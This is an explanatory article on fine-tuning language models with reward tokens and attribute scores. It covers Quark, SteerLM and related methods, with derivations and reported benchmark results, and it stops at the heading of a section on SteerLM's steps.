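# Quantized reward tokens and attribute scores in language model fine-tuning

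## What it means to train a language model on its own scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$, and it generates text by sampling from these probabilities. Developers use further training, called fine-tuning, to make the responses they want more probable. One way to do this is to score each training response for quality, write the score into the text next to the response, and train the model in the ordinary way. A user can then put a score in the prompt and may get a response that matches it.

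The score is a *reward*, a number that measures how good an output is by some standard, such as low toxicity or helpfulness. People can assign rewards by hand, but for large amounts of text developers use a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a reward. They usually train it on pairs of responses to give the higher reward to the one a person picked as better.

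### The common recipe

The steps vary little from method to method:

1. Collect responses to a set of prompts, from an existing dataset or by sampling from the model itself.
2. Score each response.
3. Write the score into the input, ahead of the response.
4. Train the model to predict the response from the prompt and the score together.
5. At generation time, write the wanted score in the same place.

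Suppose the training data contain two answers to a question about resetting a router. One is a curt "read the manual", which the reward model scores 2 out of 9, and the other is a clear set of instructions, which it scores 8. Each answer goes into its own training text, after the question and the score. With enough such texts, the language model learns what kind of answer tends to follow each score, so a user who wants instructions writes an 8 after the question.

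Step 4 needs nothing new. The loss is the usual next-token loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, r, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, $r$ the score and $\theta$ the model's parameters. It falls as the model gives more probability to the token that in fact came next. Delete $r$ and what remains is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training of a model to predict given example responses. Adding $r$ is a case of *conditioning*: giving the model a piece of information in its input so that the output depends on it. The score the user asks for is the *requested level*. The output may well get a different score, and a plot of the measured score against the requested level is the method's *response curve*.

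Bad responses stay in the training data. In ordinary SFT, a developer would throw out the curt answer because the model would learn to imitate it. Labeling the answer with a score of 2 reduces that harm, and the model still learns something about routers and English from it.

### The rival: reinforcement learning

The established way to use a reward model is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For years that algorithm was most often *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers usually add a penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution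 has moved from another. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi$ for the tuned one, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the KL penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. The penalty changes the best model to the original one with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward: $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$.

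RLHF also takes a lot of compute and is fiddly to run. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) criticize such methods for relying on additional models, which often double the number of parameters to train, and on special tricks to keep training stable. The recipe above appeals mainly because it needs only a scorer and a next-token loss.

### What conditioning does to the probabilities

The recipe has an exact description. Suppose the training responses come from a model with probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and the scorer gives response $y$ the label $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x, y)$. That response and that label then turn up together with frequency $p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y)$. Given enough data and a large enough network, training reproduces the frequencies found among the examples that carry the label $r$:

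$$p(y \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y).$$

This is Bayes' rule, and the denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, and a panel of human raters who label answers "high" or "low" and do not always agree.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of "high" | Product | Probability once "high" is requested |
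|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.17, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The best answer has gone from least likely to most likely, but the model still gives the worst answer more than one time in six. Raters would rate about 46 percent of the new outputs high, up from 17 percent, while a model that always gave answer C would reach 80 percent. Conditioning reweights the answers the model already produces and does not maximize the reward, so an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user requests.

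The shortfall occurs even without disagreement among raters. A reward model returns the same number each time for the same text, so each chance in the third column becomes 0 or 1. Suppose B and C both count as high and A does not. Requesting "high" now removes A but leaves B at 0.75 and C at 0.25, the same ratio as before, even if C is a much better answer than B, because both have the same label.

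The RLHF optimum is exactly the last column of the table when the reward is the logarithm of the chance of "high" and $\beta$ is 1. Halving $\beta$ squares the weights and gives 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to C. Plain conditioning has no such parameter, but a developer can get the same effect with a second round of training. If the developer samples from the model with "high" requested, scores the samples and trains on those alone, the second round also gives 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83. This is one reason to repeat the recipe on the model's own fresh outputs.

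Asking for the top score does give the best behavior in one case, when outcomes are deterministic, the request is exactly the best achievable total, and that total occurs in the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove this for agents that act over many steps in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They also derive the identity above for these agents and observe that the conditioned agent "re-weights the behavior" found in its data.

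Each condition matters. Their counterexample for noisy outcomes also applies to text. Suppose one answer always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a 1 gives only the second answer, which earns 0.1 on average. Even when the last condition holds, their bound on the learning error grows as the requested value gets rarer in the data, and the highest scores are usually rare.

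### Where the idea came from

Language models were conditioned on labels before they were conditioned on rewards. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text with *control codes* in front. These were short labels that mostly recorded where the text came from, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of text $x$ given code $c$, with the ordinary loss. For reviews, the codes included the star rating. "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. So a written number was already steering quality, although customers had supplied it and nobody was trying to optimize it.

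The idea appeared the same year in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. The standard approach predicts rewards and uses the predictions to pick actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead, as a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past behavior can serve as training data without extra work, because it correctly demonstrates how to get the reward it produced.

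Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently reached the same conclusion, that an attempt with a mediocre reward is a good example of how to get that reward. They started from reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence and split its solution into two factors. One is the distribution of behavior given a total reward, which is the same as in the old data. The other is the distribution of total rewards to aim for, which is shifted towards high values. Learning the first is pure imitation, so all of the improvement comes from the choice of which total reward to request. They reported that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

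*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) became the popular version of this method. It trained the architecture behind GPT on recorded episodes of games and simulated robots. At every step the model receives the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards still to come, followed by the state of the environment, and then predicts the action. To use the model, one sets a target return at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Over nine simulated locomotion datasets it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, against 46.4 for plain imitation of the same data. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated, and in the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a return higher than any in the data raised the score further. The identity does not guarantee that improvement, but a trained network only approximates the identity and can generalize beyond its data.

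Chen and colleagues also tested whether the bad episodes were worth keeping by comparing the Decision Transformer with a model that imitated only the best 10 percent of the data. On the robot data the two scored about the same, 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for the imitator. On Atari, with far less data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 in Breakout, compared with 28.5 for imitating the best 10 percent and 138.9 for imitating everything. It did not score highest in every game (imitating everything was slightly better in Qbert), but the pattern makes sense because discarding data hurts most when there is little of it.

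A language model's response is the one-step case of this. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the reward comes once, at the end. The return-to-go is then just the reward, so one score at the front is enough. Lambert notes that RLHF makes the same simplification, known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem. Some of the worst failures that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found, including a need for data that grows exponentially with the number of steps, cannot arise when there is only one step, though they can return in long conversations.

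Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, went back to writing the reward as text, using only two tokens. They scored every sentence or line of the training data and put a "good" token before those above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They then generated text starting from the "good" token. In models of 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score of the outputs fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

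They compared this method with four other ways of using the scores, including filtering out the bad text, and measured the trade-off between good behavior and general ability on three tasks. Only the two-token method was always on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no objective can be improved without making another worse. However, the tokens worked much better when present from the start of training than when added by fine-tuning a finished model.

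Adding the tokens late also raises a practical problem, because a finished model doesn't have them in its vocabulary. Each new token needs an *embedding*, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes starting training with each new embedding set to the average of all existing embeddings plus a little noise.

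Good and bad labels are still in use, mostly in robotics. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) conditions a robot's control model on a binary label for whether an action turned out better than expected, and *ALIGN* (2026) works on the same kind of training. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) has a similar name but describes a different method, in which the agent takes as input which reward function applies rather than a target score.

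### What divides the methods

Two labels are too coarse for a user who wants a particular level. Quark instead ranks all scored outputs by reward and divides the ranking into $K$ equal groups, or *buckets*. Each bucket gets a *reward token*, a new vocabulary item with its own learned embedding. The alternative is a *score prompt*, which gives the wanted values as ordinary text. SteerLM uses *attribute scores*, each a whole number that rates one named quality on a fixed scale, such as 6 out of 9 for humor. Rewards-in-Context uses decimals.

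Each bucket has its share of the data, even the top one, whereas a particular high number may hardly occur. But a new bucket token has no meaning to the model at first, and its form doesn't place bucket 4 between buckets 3 and 5. With written numbers, the model can use what it already knows about numbers, though whether it treats 8 as more than 7 in this setting has to be tested.

Imitation may also not be enough, because the next-token loss doesn't measure whether a response written under a requested score of 8 would receive an 8. A model that makes only partial use of the number can still predict most tokens well. Kumar and colleagues raised this concern in 2019 and used multiplication to combine the target with every layer of their network, so that it had to affect the output. A developer can go further by scoring the model's responses and training against any mismatch with the requested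 scores, but this brings back some of the machinery the recipe was meant to avoid.

The identity still holds when $r$ is a list of scores, but a list makes it easy to ask for combinations that are rare in the data, such as very funny and entirely harmless. Users also tend to think in *preference weights*, numbers summing to one that represent how much they care about each objective. Someone must convert weights such as "70 percent helpful, 30 percent harmless" into scores that the model can reach.

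## Ranked buckets with one learned token each: Quark

Lu and colleagues designed Quark, short for "Quantized Reward Konditioning", in 2022 to make an already trained model unlearn unwanted behavior, such as producing toxic or repetitive text. Fine-tuning on clean text is difficult because suitable text is hard to collect, and the model may overfit to it and lose other abilities. A detector can score a complete text for the unwanted behavior, but no gradient runs from that score back to the tokens the model chose. Reinforcement learning can still use such scores for training, and Quark tries to do the same with a much simpler method.

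### Ranking in place of a value function

PPO raises the probability of a response according to how far its reward exceeds an expected value. If all the responses to a prompt scored between 0.8 and 0.9, an algorithm that used the raw scores would raise the probability of every one by a similar amount, with only a small difference between better and worse responses. PPO therefore trains a *value function*, a second network that predicts the reward from the text so far, and subtracts its prediction from the reward. Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid both this network and PPO's "finicky" settings, which limit the size of each update and adjust the KL penalty during training.

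Sorting compares responses without a second network. A response's bucket depends only on how its reward ranks against the others, so doubling every reward leaves the buckets unchanged, but sorting also discards the distances between rewards.

After sorting, Quark uses ordinary language-model training with one extra term in the loss. This training takes a few lines of code in a standard library. Quark combines a reward in the input, from the Decision Transformer, with learned codes from CTRL and a KL penalty from PPO. Its main addition is that the model keeps producing its own training data.

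### The loop

1. Sample a response to each training prompt from the original model, score the responses and put them in a pool. A developer who already has suitable text can fill the pool with that instead.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into $K$ equal buckets. Every response in bucket $k$ gets the reward token $r_k$, with $r_K$ for the best bucket.
3. Train on batches drawn from all the buckets, with the reward token in front of the prompt.
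4. Put $r_K$ in front of each training prompt, sample new responses, score them, add them to the pool and go back to step 2.

A user of the finished model also puts $r_K$ in front of the prompt.

Old responses stay in the pool, but their tokens can change as new responses are added. A response that was in the top fifth at the start may be average after ten rounds, because the model has since produced many better ones. The token $r_K$ therefore means "among the best so far", a standard that rises as the pool improves. In the toxicity experiments, Lu and colleagues used five buckets and sampled new text 16 times over 8,000 training steps, which took about 100 GPU hours.

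Step 3 maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\,C_k(x,y)\Big],$$

where $B_k$ is the set of prompts and responses in bucket $k$, and the penalty is

$$C_k(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_k,y_{<t})\big).$$

The two sums average within each bucket and then across buckets, so every bucket counts equally. The first term in the brackets is the usual log-probability of the response, given the prompt and the token. The penalty compares the tuned model $p_\theta$ with the original model $p_0$ at each of the $T$ positions in the response, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

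This penalty differs from the RLHF penalty in two ways. RLHF implementations usually use sampled tokens to estimate the divergence, while Quark computes it exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary at every position. Quark also puts the original model first in the divergence, so the penalty grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for a word the original would have used approaches zero. This helps the tuned model keep the original's range of language.

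A little algebra shows how strong the protection is. Only the part $-\sum_v p_0(v)\log p_\theta(v)$ of each divergence depends on the parameters, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. That is the loss for imitating the original model. Write $q_k(v)$ for how often $v$ comes next at some position in bucket $k$. The best achievable prediction at that position is then

$$p_\theta(v) = \frac{q_k(v)+\beta\,p_0(v)}{1+\beta}.$$

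With the $\beta$ of 0.05 used for toxicity, this mixture is about 95 percent bucket and 5 percent original model. Even a perfectly trained model would give every word at least 1/21 of its original probability.

### What a request for the top bucket amounts to

Leave the penalty aside for a moment and take a single prompt, a large pool of responses from the original model, and no ties. The top bucket holds the responses whose reward exceeds some threshold $\tau$, and the original model produces such a response with probability $1/K$. The chance that a response carries the top token is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so Bayes' rule gives

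$$p(y\mid x,r_K)=\begin{cases}K\,p_0(y\mid x) & \text{if } r(x,y)\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the original distribution cut down to its best $1/K$ and scaled back up. The distance moved follows at once, because the ratio of new to old probability is $K$ for every response that survives:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,r_K)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\log K.$$

For five buckets that is 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). The result doesn't depend on the rewards, so a developer who picks $K$ before seeing any scores has already decided how far the first round will move the model. Going from three buckets to nine adds only 1.1 nats.

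*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples $K$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on the winners without any reward token. RAFT and Quark both select one response in $K$, but with $K=5$, RAFT's best of five averages the 83rd percentile of the original model's responses, while Quark's top fifth averages the 90th. Best-of-five also moves the model less, with a KL divergence from the original of $\log 5 - 4/5$, or 0.81 nats.

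Later rounds go beyond $\log K$. Suppose the second round doubles the pool with samples from the top fifth. For every 100 original responses there are now 100 new ones, and 120 of these 200 lie in what was the top fifth. The new top bucket holds 40 responses, the best third of the 120. The top token now represents the best fifteenth of the original distribution, at a distance of 2.71 nats. By the same reasoning, another round gives the best 35th and 3.56 nats. Training only on fresh samples would be faster, reaching the best 25th in the second round. Keeping the old responses therefore slows progress, as does the KL penalty. Real networks also learn each bucket imperfectly, so these figures are upper bounds.

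### Ranking across prompts

The derivation assumed one prompt. Quark sorts all prompts' responses together, and this changes the meaning of the top token. Some prompts invite toxic text and others don't. Let $s(x)$ be the share of responses to prompt $x$ that clear the common threshold. These shares average $1/K$ over the prompts, but each can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the distance moved on a given prompt becomes $-\log s(x)$. Take $K=5$ and only two prompts:

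| Prompt | Its responses that reach the top bucket | Its part of the top bucket | Distance moved when a user requests the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 36% | 90% | 1.02 nats |
| Provoking | 4% | 10% | 3.22 nats |

Responses to the provoking prompt have to change more, but that prompt supplies only a tenth of the examples. If none of its responses clears the threshold, it supplies none, and the model has to generalize from the top token's examples on other prompts. Repeated sampling helps somewhat, because a response that clears the threshold by chance in an early round can lead to more like it in later rounds.

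Ranking is a worse substitute for PPO's value function here than it first appears. The value function takes the prompt as input, so it predicts a lower reward for responses to a provoking prompt, and a decent response there gets more credit. A pooled ranking doesn't adjust for the prompt. Ranking within each prompt would be difficult because the algorithm as written samples only one response per prompt in each round, which leaves few responses to compare.

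Pooling responses across prompts is still defensible for toxicity, because the score comes from a classifier meant to apply the same scale to any text, and a user wants harmless output whatever the prompt. Pooling is harder to defend for the reward models common in RLHF. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference $r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})$. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves that loss unchanged, so training does not make a 7 on one prompt comparable with a 7 on another. Dong and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat each prompt separately.

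Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, ran into the problem when they rebuilt Quark for summarizing Reddit posts. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. They ranked summaries within each post, and report that this change was "crucial for training". Ranking within posts takes far more sampling, and each round used 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, or nearly 200,000 summaries. The model trained on two summaries per bucket for each post. They also dropped the KL penalty, which had little effect in their setting, perhaps because they started from a model that already knew how to summarize.

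Their version of Quark reached an average reward of 3.52, compared with 3.38 for a PPO model and 2.89 for the starting model. It used 19,000 training prompts, while PPO used 116,000. But when GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries, it chose Quark's only 36 percent of the time. The PPO summaries were over a third longer, and GPT-4 tends to favor longer ones, so it isn't clear which measure is more reliable.

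### The experiments on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on three unwanted behaviors of GPT-2. For toxicity, they trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to lead to offensive text. The reward was the score from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. They tested the model on 10,000 openings that were not themselves toxic, sampling 25 continuations of each and counting how often at least one was toxic. To check fluency, they measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger GPT-2 model. They also tested on WritingPrompts, a set of story openings absent from the training data.

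| Model | Chance of a toxic output in 25 | Perplexity | Chance of a toxic output in 25, story openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 |

DExperts adjusts a model's word choices during generation without changing its parameters, using one model trained on toxic text and another trained on harmless text. Quark and PPO both reduced toxicity far more, with much less loss of fluency. Requesting worse buckets from Quark also gave steadily more toxic text, so the tokens for those buckets had acquired meanings too.

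The lead over PPO is less certain. Lu and colleagues wrote the PPO baseline themselves, and they lacked the compute to repeat runs with enough random seeds for error bars. On the main test, human raters picked Quark's text as less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons and PPO's in another 12 percent, with no preference in the rest. They favored Quark for fluency by 28 percent to 18. On the story openings, they picked Quark's text as less toxic more often than PPO's, by 15 percent to 8.

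One ablation gives a rough idea of the noise. It replaced the exact KL penalty with an approximate one that takes less compute and uses only the token in the training text. The chance of a toxic output was 0.038 with the approximate penalty, 0.031 with no penalty and 0.035 with the exact one, and the perplexities were 13.86, 13.29 and 12.72. Lu and colleagues suspect that the approximation adds noise, but there may be a simpler explanation. In the loss as printed, the approximate penalty contributes $\beta\log p_\theta(y_t)$ plus a constant, which only adds a little weight to the first term. It would then not keep the model close to the original, and the run should match the one without a penalty. If so, the gap of 0.007 between those two runs is due to chance, and it is nearly as large as the gap of 0.009 between Quark and PPO.

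Perspective API, which scores toxicity, also changes over time. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the Quark model in late 2023 with the then-current version, the probability of a toxic output was 0.018, half the original figure. Toxicity scores from different years therefore can't be compared unless someone rescores all the outputs on the same version.

*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), published a year after Quark with the same first author, gives a closer comparison of Quark and PPO. It trains a small model to steer a frozen larger one by multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities. The paper uses Quark by default but also tests PPO with the rest of the setup unchanged. With GPT-2 as the frozen model, the chance of a toxic output was 0.029 with PPO and 0.031 with Quark, at perplexities of 12.47 and 11.94. PPO did slightly better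 on the reward and Quark stayed slightly closer to normal language, so on this evidence the two are about equal for detoxification, though Quark is much simpler.

The sentiment experiment gave similar results. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is, and the hardest test was to continue a negative opening positively. GPT-2 almost never did this, while PPO did it 43 percent of the time and Quark 47 percent. From neutral openings, PPO and Quark both produced positive continuations about 95 percent of the time. With pooled ranking, negative openings would supply few examples for Quark's top bucket, but this may not be why they stayed hard, since PPO had nearly the same trouble without pooling. When the task was to continue positive openings negatively, 27.5 percent of Quark's continuations were still positive, compared with 32.2 percent of PPO's.

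The third habit was repetition. Small language models that always choose the most likely next word tend to fall into loops, such as a text in which the same officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. The reward was the share of distinct word sequences in the text, and Quark used eight buckets. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with *unlikelihood* training, which uses a loss that directly lowers the probability of listed unwanted tokens, but ran no PPO baseline for this task. Human raters scored overall quality out of 5.

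| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 19% | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood beat Quark when each was used alone, as expected of a loss that acts on each repeated token rather than on a score for the whole text. The two combined surprisingly well, judged against the 4.07 that raters gave the real Wikipedia text. Because Quark trains with an ordinary loss, a developer can add another loss without redesigning anything, and this may be the best practical argument for Quark in the experiments.

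### Which part does the work

The toxicity ablations varied how Quark draws new samples and which buckets it trains on. Each score below is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over the validation prompts.

| New samples come from | Training uses | Worst toxicity of 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, top token | All buckets | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Tuned model, random token | All buckets | 0.286 | 12.40 |
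| Original model | All buckets | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Tuned model, top token | Best bucket only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Tuned model, no token | Best bucket only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Sampling with the top token matters most. If new samples come from the original model instead, the pool never improves, and the top token still represents roughly the best fifth of GPT-2's usual output. The chance of a toxic output is then 0.183, compared with 0.035 for the full method. Conditioning alone therefore accounts for much of the drop from GPT-2's 0.52, and the repeated search for better samples accounts for the rest. Sampling with random tokens is hardly better than sampling from the original model, since four times out of five it adds text from a bucket other than the best.

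Sampling more often helps for the same reason. With the number of training steps fixed, more rounds of sampling made the text less toxic and more varied. Perplexity fell at first and then rose. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to less overfitting and the rise to the usual tradeoff between language quality and reward.

Increasing the number of buckets from three to nine also lowered toxicity and slightly reduced fluency. The $\log K$ result predicts this, because a finer division makes the top bucket more selective and moves the model further. Increasing $\beta$ had the opposite effect. A developer can therefore adjust the same trade-off through the data, by changing the number of buckets, or through the loss, by changing $\beta$.

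Training on the best bucket alone produces the least toxic text, with a 0.014 probability of a toxic output, but it also makes the text more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences drops from 0.79 to 0.43, so the lower toxicity comes partly from the model repeating a few safe phrases. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of texts. Ranking samples from all prompts together could make this worse, because the best bucket then draws mostly on the easiest prompts. RAFT also trains only on the best samples, but it takes one from every prompt. Whatever the cause, the result supports keeping the worse buckets in training.

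The last row of the table is harder to understand. If every training example comes from the best bucket, they all carry the same token, so the token gives the model no information and removing it should change little. Yet the chance of a toxic output was 0.146 without the token and 0.014 with it. The two runs may have differed in some other respect, but Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap. They treat the row as evidence that the tokens are needed. The loss of variety when training drops the other buckets is safer evidence for that conclusion.

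### Several rewards at once

Lu and colleagues left controlling several rewards at once to future work, and two groups that shared members with theirs worked on it in 2023. The simplest approach is to multiply the rewards and run Quark on the product. The alternative is to rank the pool once per reward and give each response one token from each ranking. With three rewards and five buckets each, this takes 15 tokens, and a user requests the top token for each reward.

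Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, used separate tokens to improve the explanations that a small model writes before answering a question. The model, T5-Large (0.7 billion parameters), first learned from explanations written by GPT-3. Four rewards measured whether an explanation was plausible, avoided repeating itself and supported the correct answer, and whether the model then answered correctly. One variant used all the tokens from the start of training, and the other added them one kind at a time.

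Separate tokens beat the product of rewards on all five question sets. The better variant led by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on an average of the four measures. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, accuracy was 57.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 62.0 percent with the product and 65.1 percent with tokens added one kind at a time. On the other four sets, having all the tokens from the start worked better than adding them one kind at a time. People preferred the resulting explanations to those of the fine-tuned model in 67 to 83 percent of cases.

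Using several rewards also requires choosing the order of their tokens in the prompt. Four rewards allow 24 orders, and adding tokens gradually on the left or right doubles that to 48. Instead of trying them all, Ramnath and colleagues ranked the rewards by how well the fine-tuned model already did on each, and tried that order and its reverse.

They also describe a weak reward, which was the probability a larger model gave to "yes" when asked whether an explanation was factually correct. The small model learned to repeat itself, because repeating a true statement, such as that a snow leopard is a cat, kept the explanation factual. When they added the reward for variety, the model began to leave its explanations unfinished. Ranking protects against badly scaled rewards but not against wrong ones, because bad text that scores high still goes into the top bucket, and the next round samples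 more of it.

Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) found the larger gain from separate tokens in *STEER*, where they trained a version of GPT-2 to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, from Shakespeare to song lyrics. They rewarded strength of style, fluency and closeness to the original meaning. GPT-2 couldn't do this task at all at first, so sampling from it would have filled the pool with useless text. They instead started the pool with 2.2 million rewrites made by another method, trained the model on those, and only then added the model's own rewrites.

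With one token for the product of the three rewards, the overall score was 19.9 out of 100. With three tokens it was 27.4, and each of the three measures improved. Hallinan and colleagues think the separate tokens carry more detailed information about each output. That is plausible, but three tokens also make a stricter request. One response in five is in the top fifth by product, but if the rewards were independent, only one in 125 would be in the top fifth on all three, a distance of 4.83 nats instead of 1.61. Some of the gain may come from this stricter request, which could have been tested by dividing the product into many more buckets.

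The same arithmetic limits how many rewards can be combined. Each added reward can make samples in the top bucket for every reward up to five times rarer in the starting pool, and rarer still if the rewards conflict. Sampling with all the top tokens in front can add more of these samples over time, provided the model produces a few to begin with.

### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

Recent work uses learned reward tokens to supplement reinforcement learning. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) train agents that complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns. They start from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that also does without a value function. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. This is close to ranking within a prompt, but if every attempt in the group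 succeeds, or every one fails, there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from. Models first fine-tuned on perfect examples are prone to this because they make nearly the same attempt each time.

Zhong and colleagues add two tokens, one for high reward and one for low. They first fine-tune the model on successful and failed attempts, each with the matching token. During GRPO, they give each attempt in a group a randomly drawn token, so that groups usually contain both good and bad attempts. At test time they use only the high token. Random tokens did badly in Quark's ablation, but Quark needs good samples because it trains the model to imitate them, whereas GRPO learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts.

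On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 48.75 percent of tasks right after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO. Fine-tuning with the two tokens, followed by plain GRPO, raised this to 73.75 percent, and using the tokens during GRPO as well raised it to 85 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the first stage, the basic recipe of training on labeled good and bad examples. Adding the tokens during GRPO didn't help when the model hadn't learned them beforehand (46.25 percent). With Llama 3.1, using the tokens in the second stage added only 2.5 points, from 46.25 to 48.75 percent. The accuracies would all fit a test of 80 tasks, in which case the second-stage gain would be two tasks for Llama and nine for Qwen.

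## Whole-number scores for named attributes: SteerLM

A user of Quark can request the top bucket, but which responses belong there depends on the rest of the pool. SteerLM scores named qualities on a fixed scale, so a user can read the request and change one part of it, for example by raising humor from 0 to 6. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) presented SteerLM as a simpler alternative to RLHF. This Dong is not the Dong of RAFT.

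The SteerLM paper objects to RLHF partly because it is hard to run and partly because it gives users too little control. RLHF combines everything people like about a response into one number and trains the model to maximize it for every user. Whoever collected the preferences has then decided how formal or playful the model will be, and users can't change it later. Some users also want a low score. A villain in a video game should be rude, for example, but a method that only maximizes reward can't aim for low scores. When NVIDIA announced SteerLM to developers, it listed game characters first among the uses, followed by formal tutors for students and single models that serve several teams in a company.

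Anyone who controls the scores can also request toxic or violent text. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers let users set only some attributes. This works when the developer runs the model, because the developer's software writes the scores into the prompt. But NVIDIA also released SteerLM models for download, and anyone who runs one can set every attribute.

### The attribute string

The scores go into the prompt as one line of text, the *attribute string*. Dong and colleagues give this example:

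`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

It describes a very funny and harmless response of middling quality. Their benchmark tests used a different string, shown in the last column.

| Field | What it rates | Example | Benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality | How good the response is overall | 6 | 9 |
| toxicity | How rude or hostile it is | 0 | 0 |
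| humor | How funny it is | 9 | 0 |
| creativity | How inventive it is | 0 | 0 |
| violence | How violent its content is | 0 | 0 |
| helpfulness | How well it serves the user's request | 5 | 9 |
| not_appropriate | How unsuitable it is | 0 | 0 |

The attributes come from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people rated each response on 13 attributes from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven and rescaled their ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They dropped attributes such as hate speech and personal information because a developer would always want those set to zero.

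Seven fields with ten values each allow ten million different strings, but Open Assistant has only 48,800 conversations, so almost none of the possible strings appear in it. To meet a request for an unusual mixture of values, the model must combine what it has learned about each field.

### The four steps

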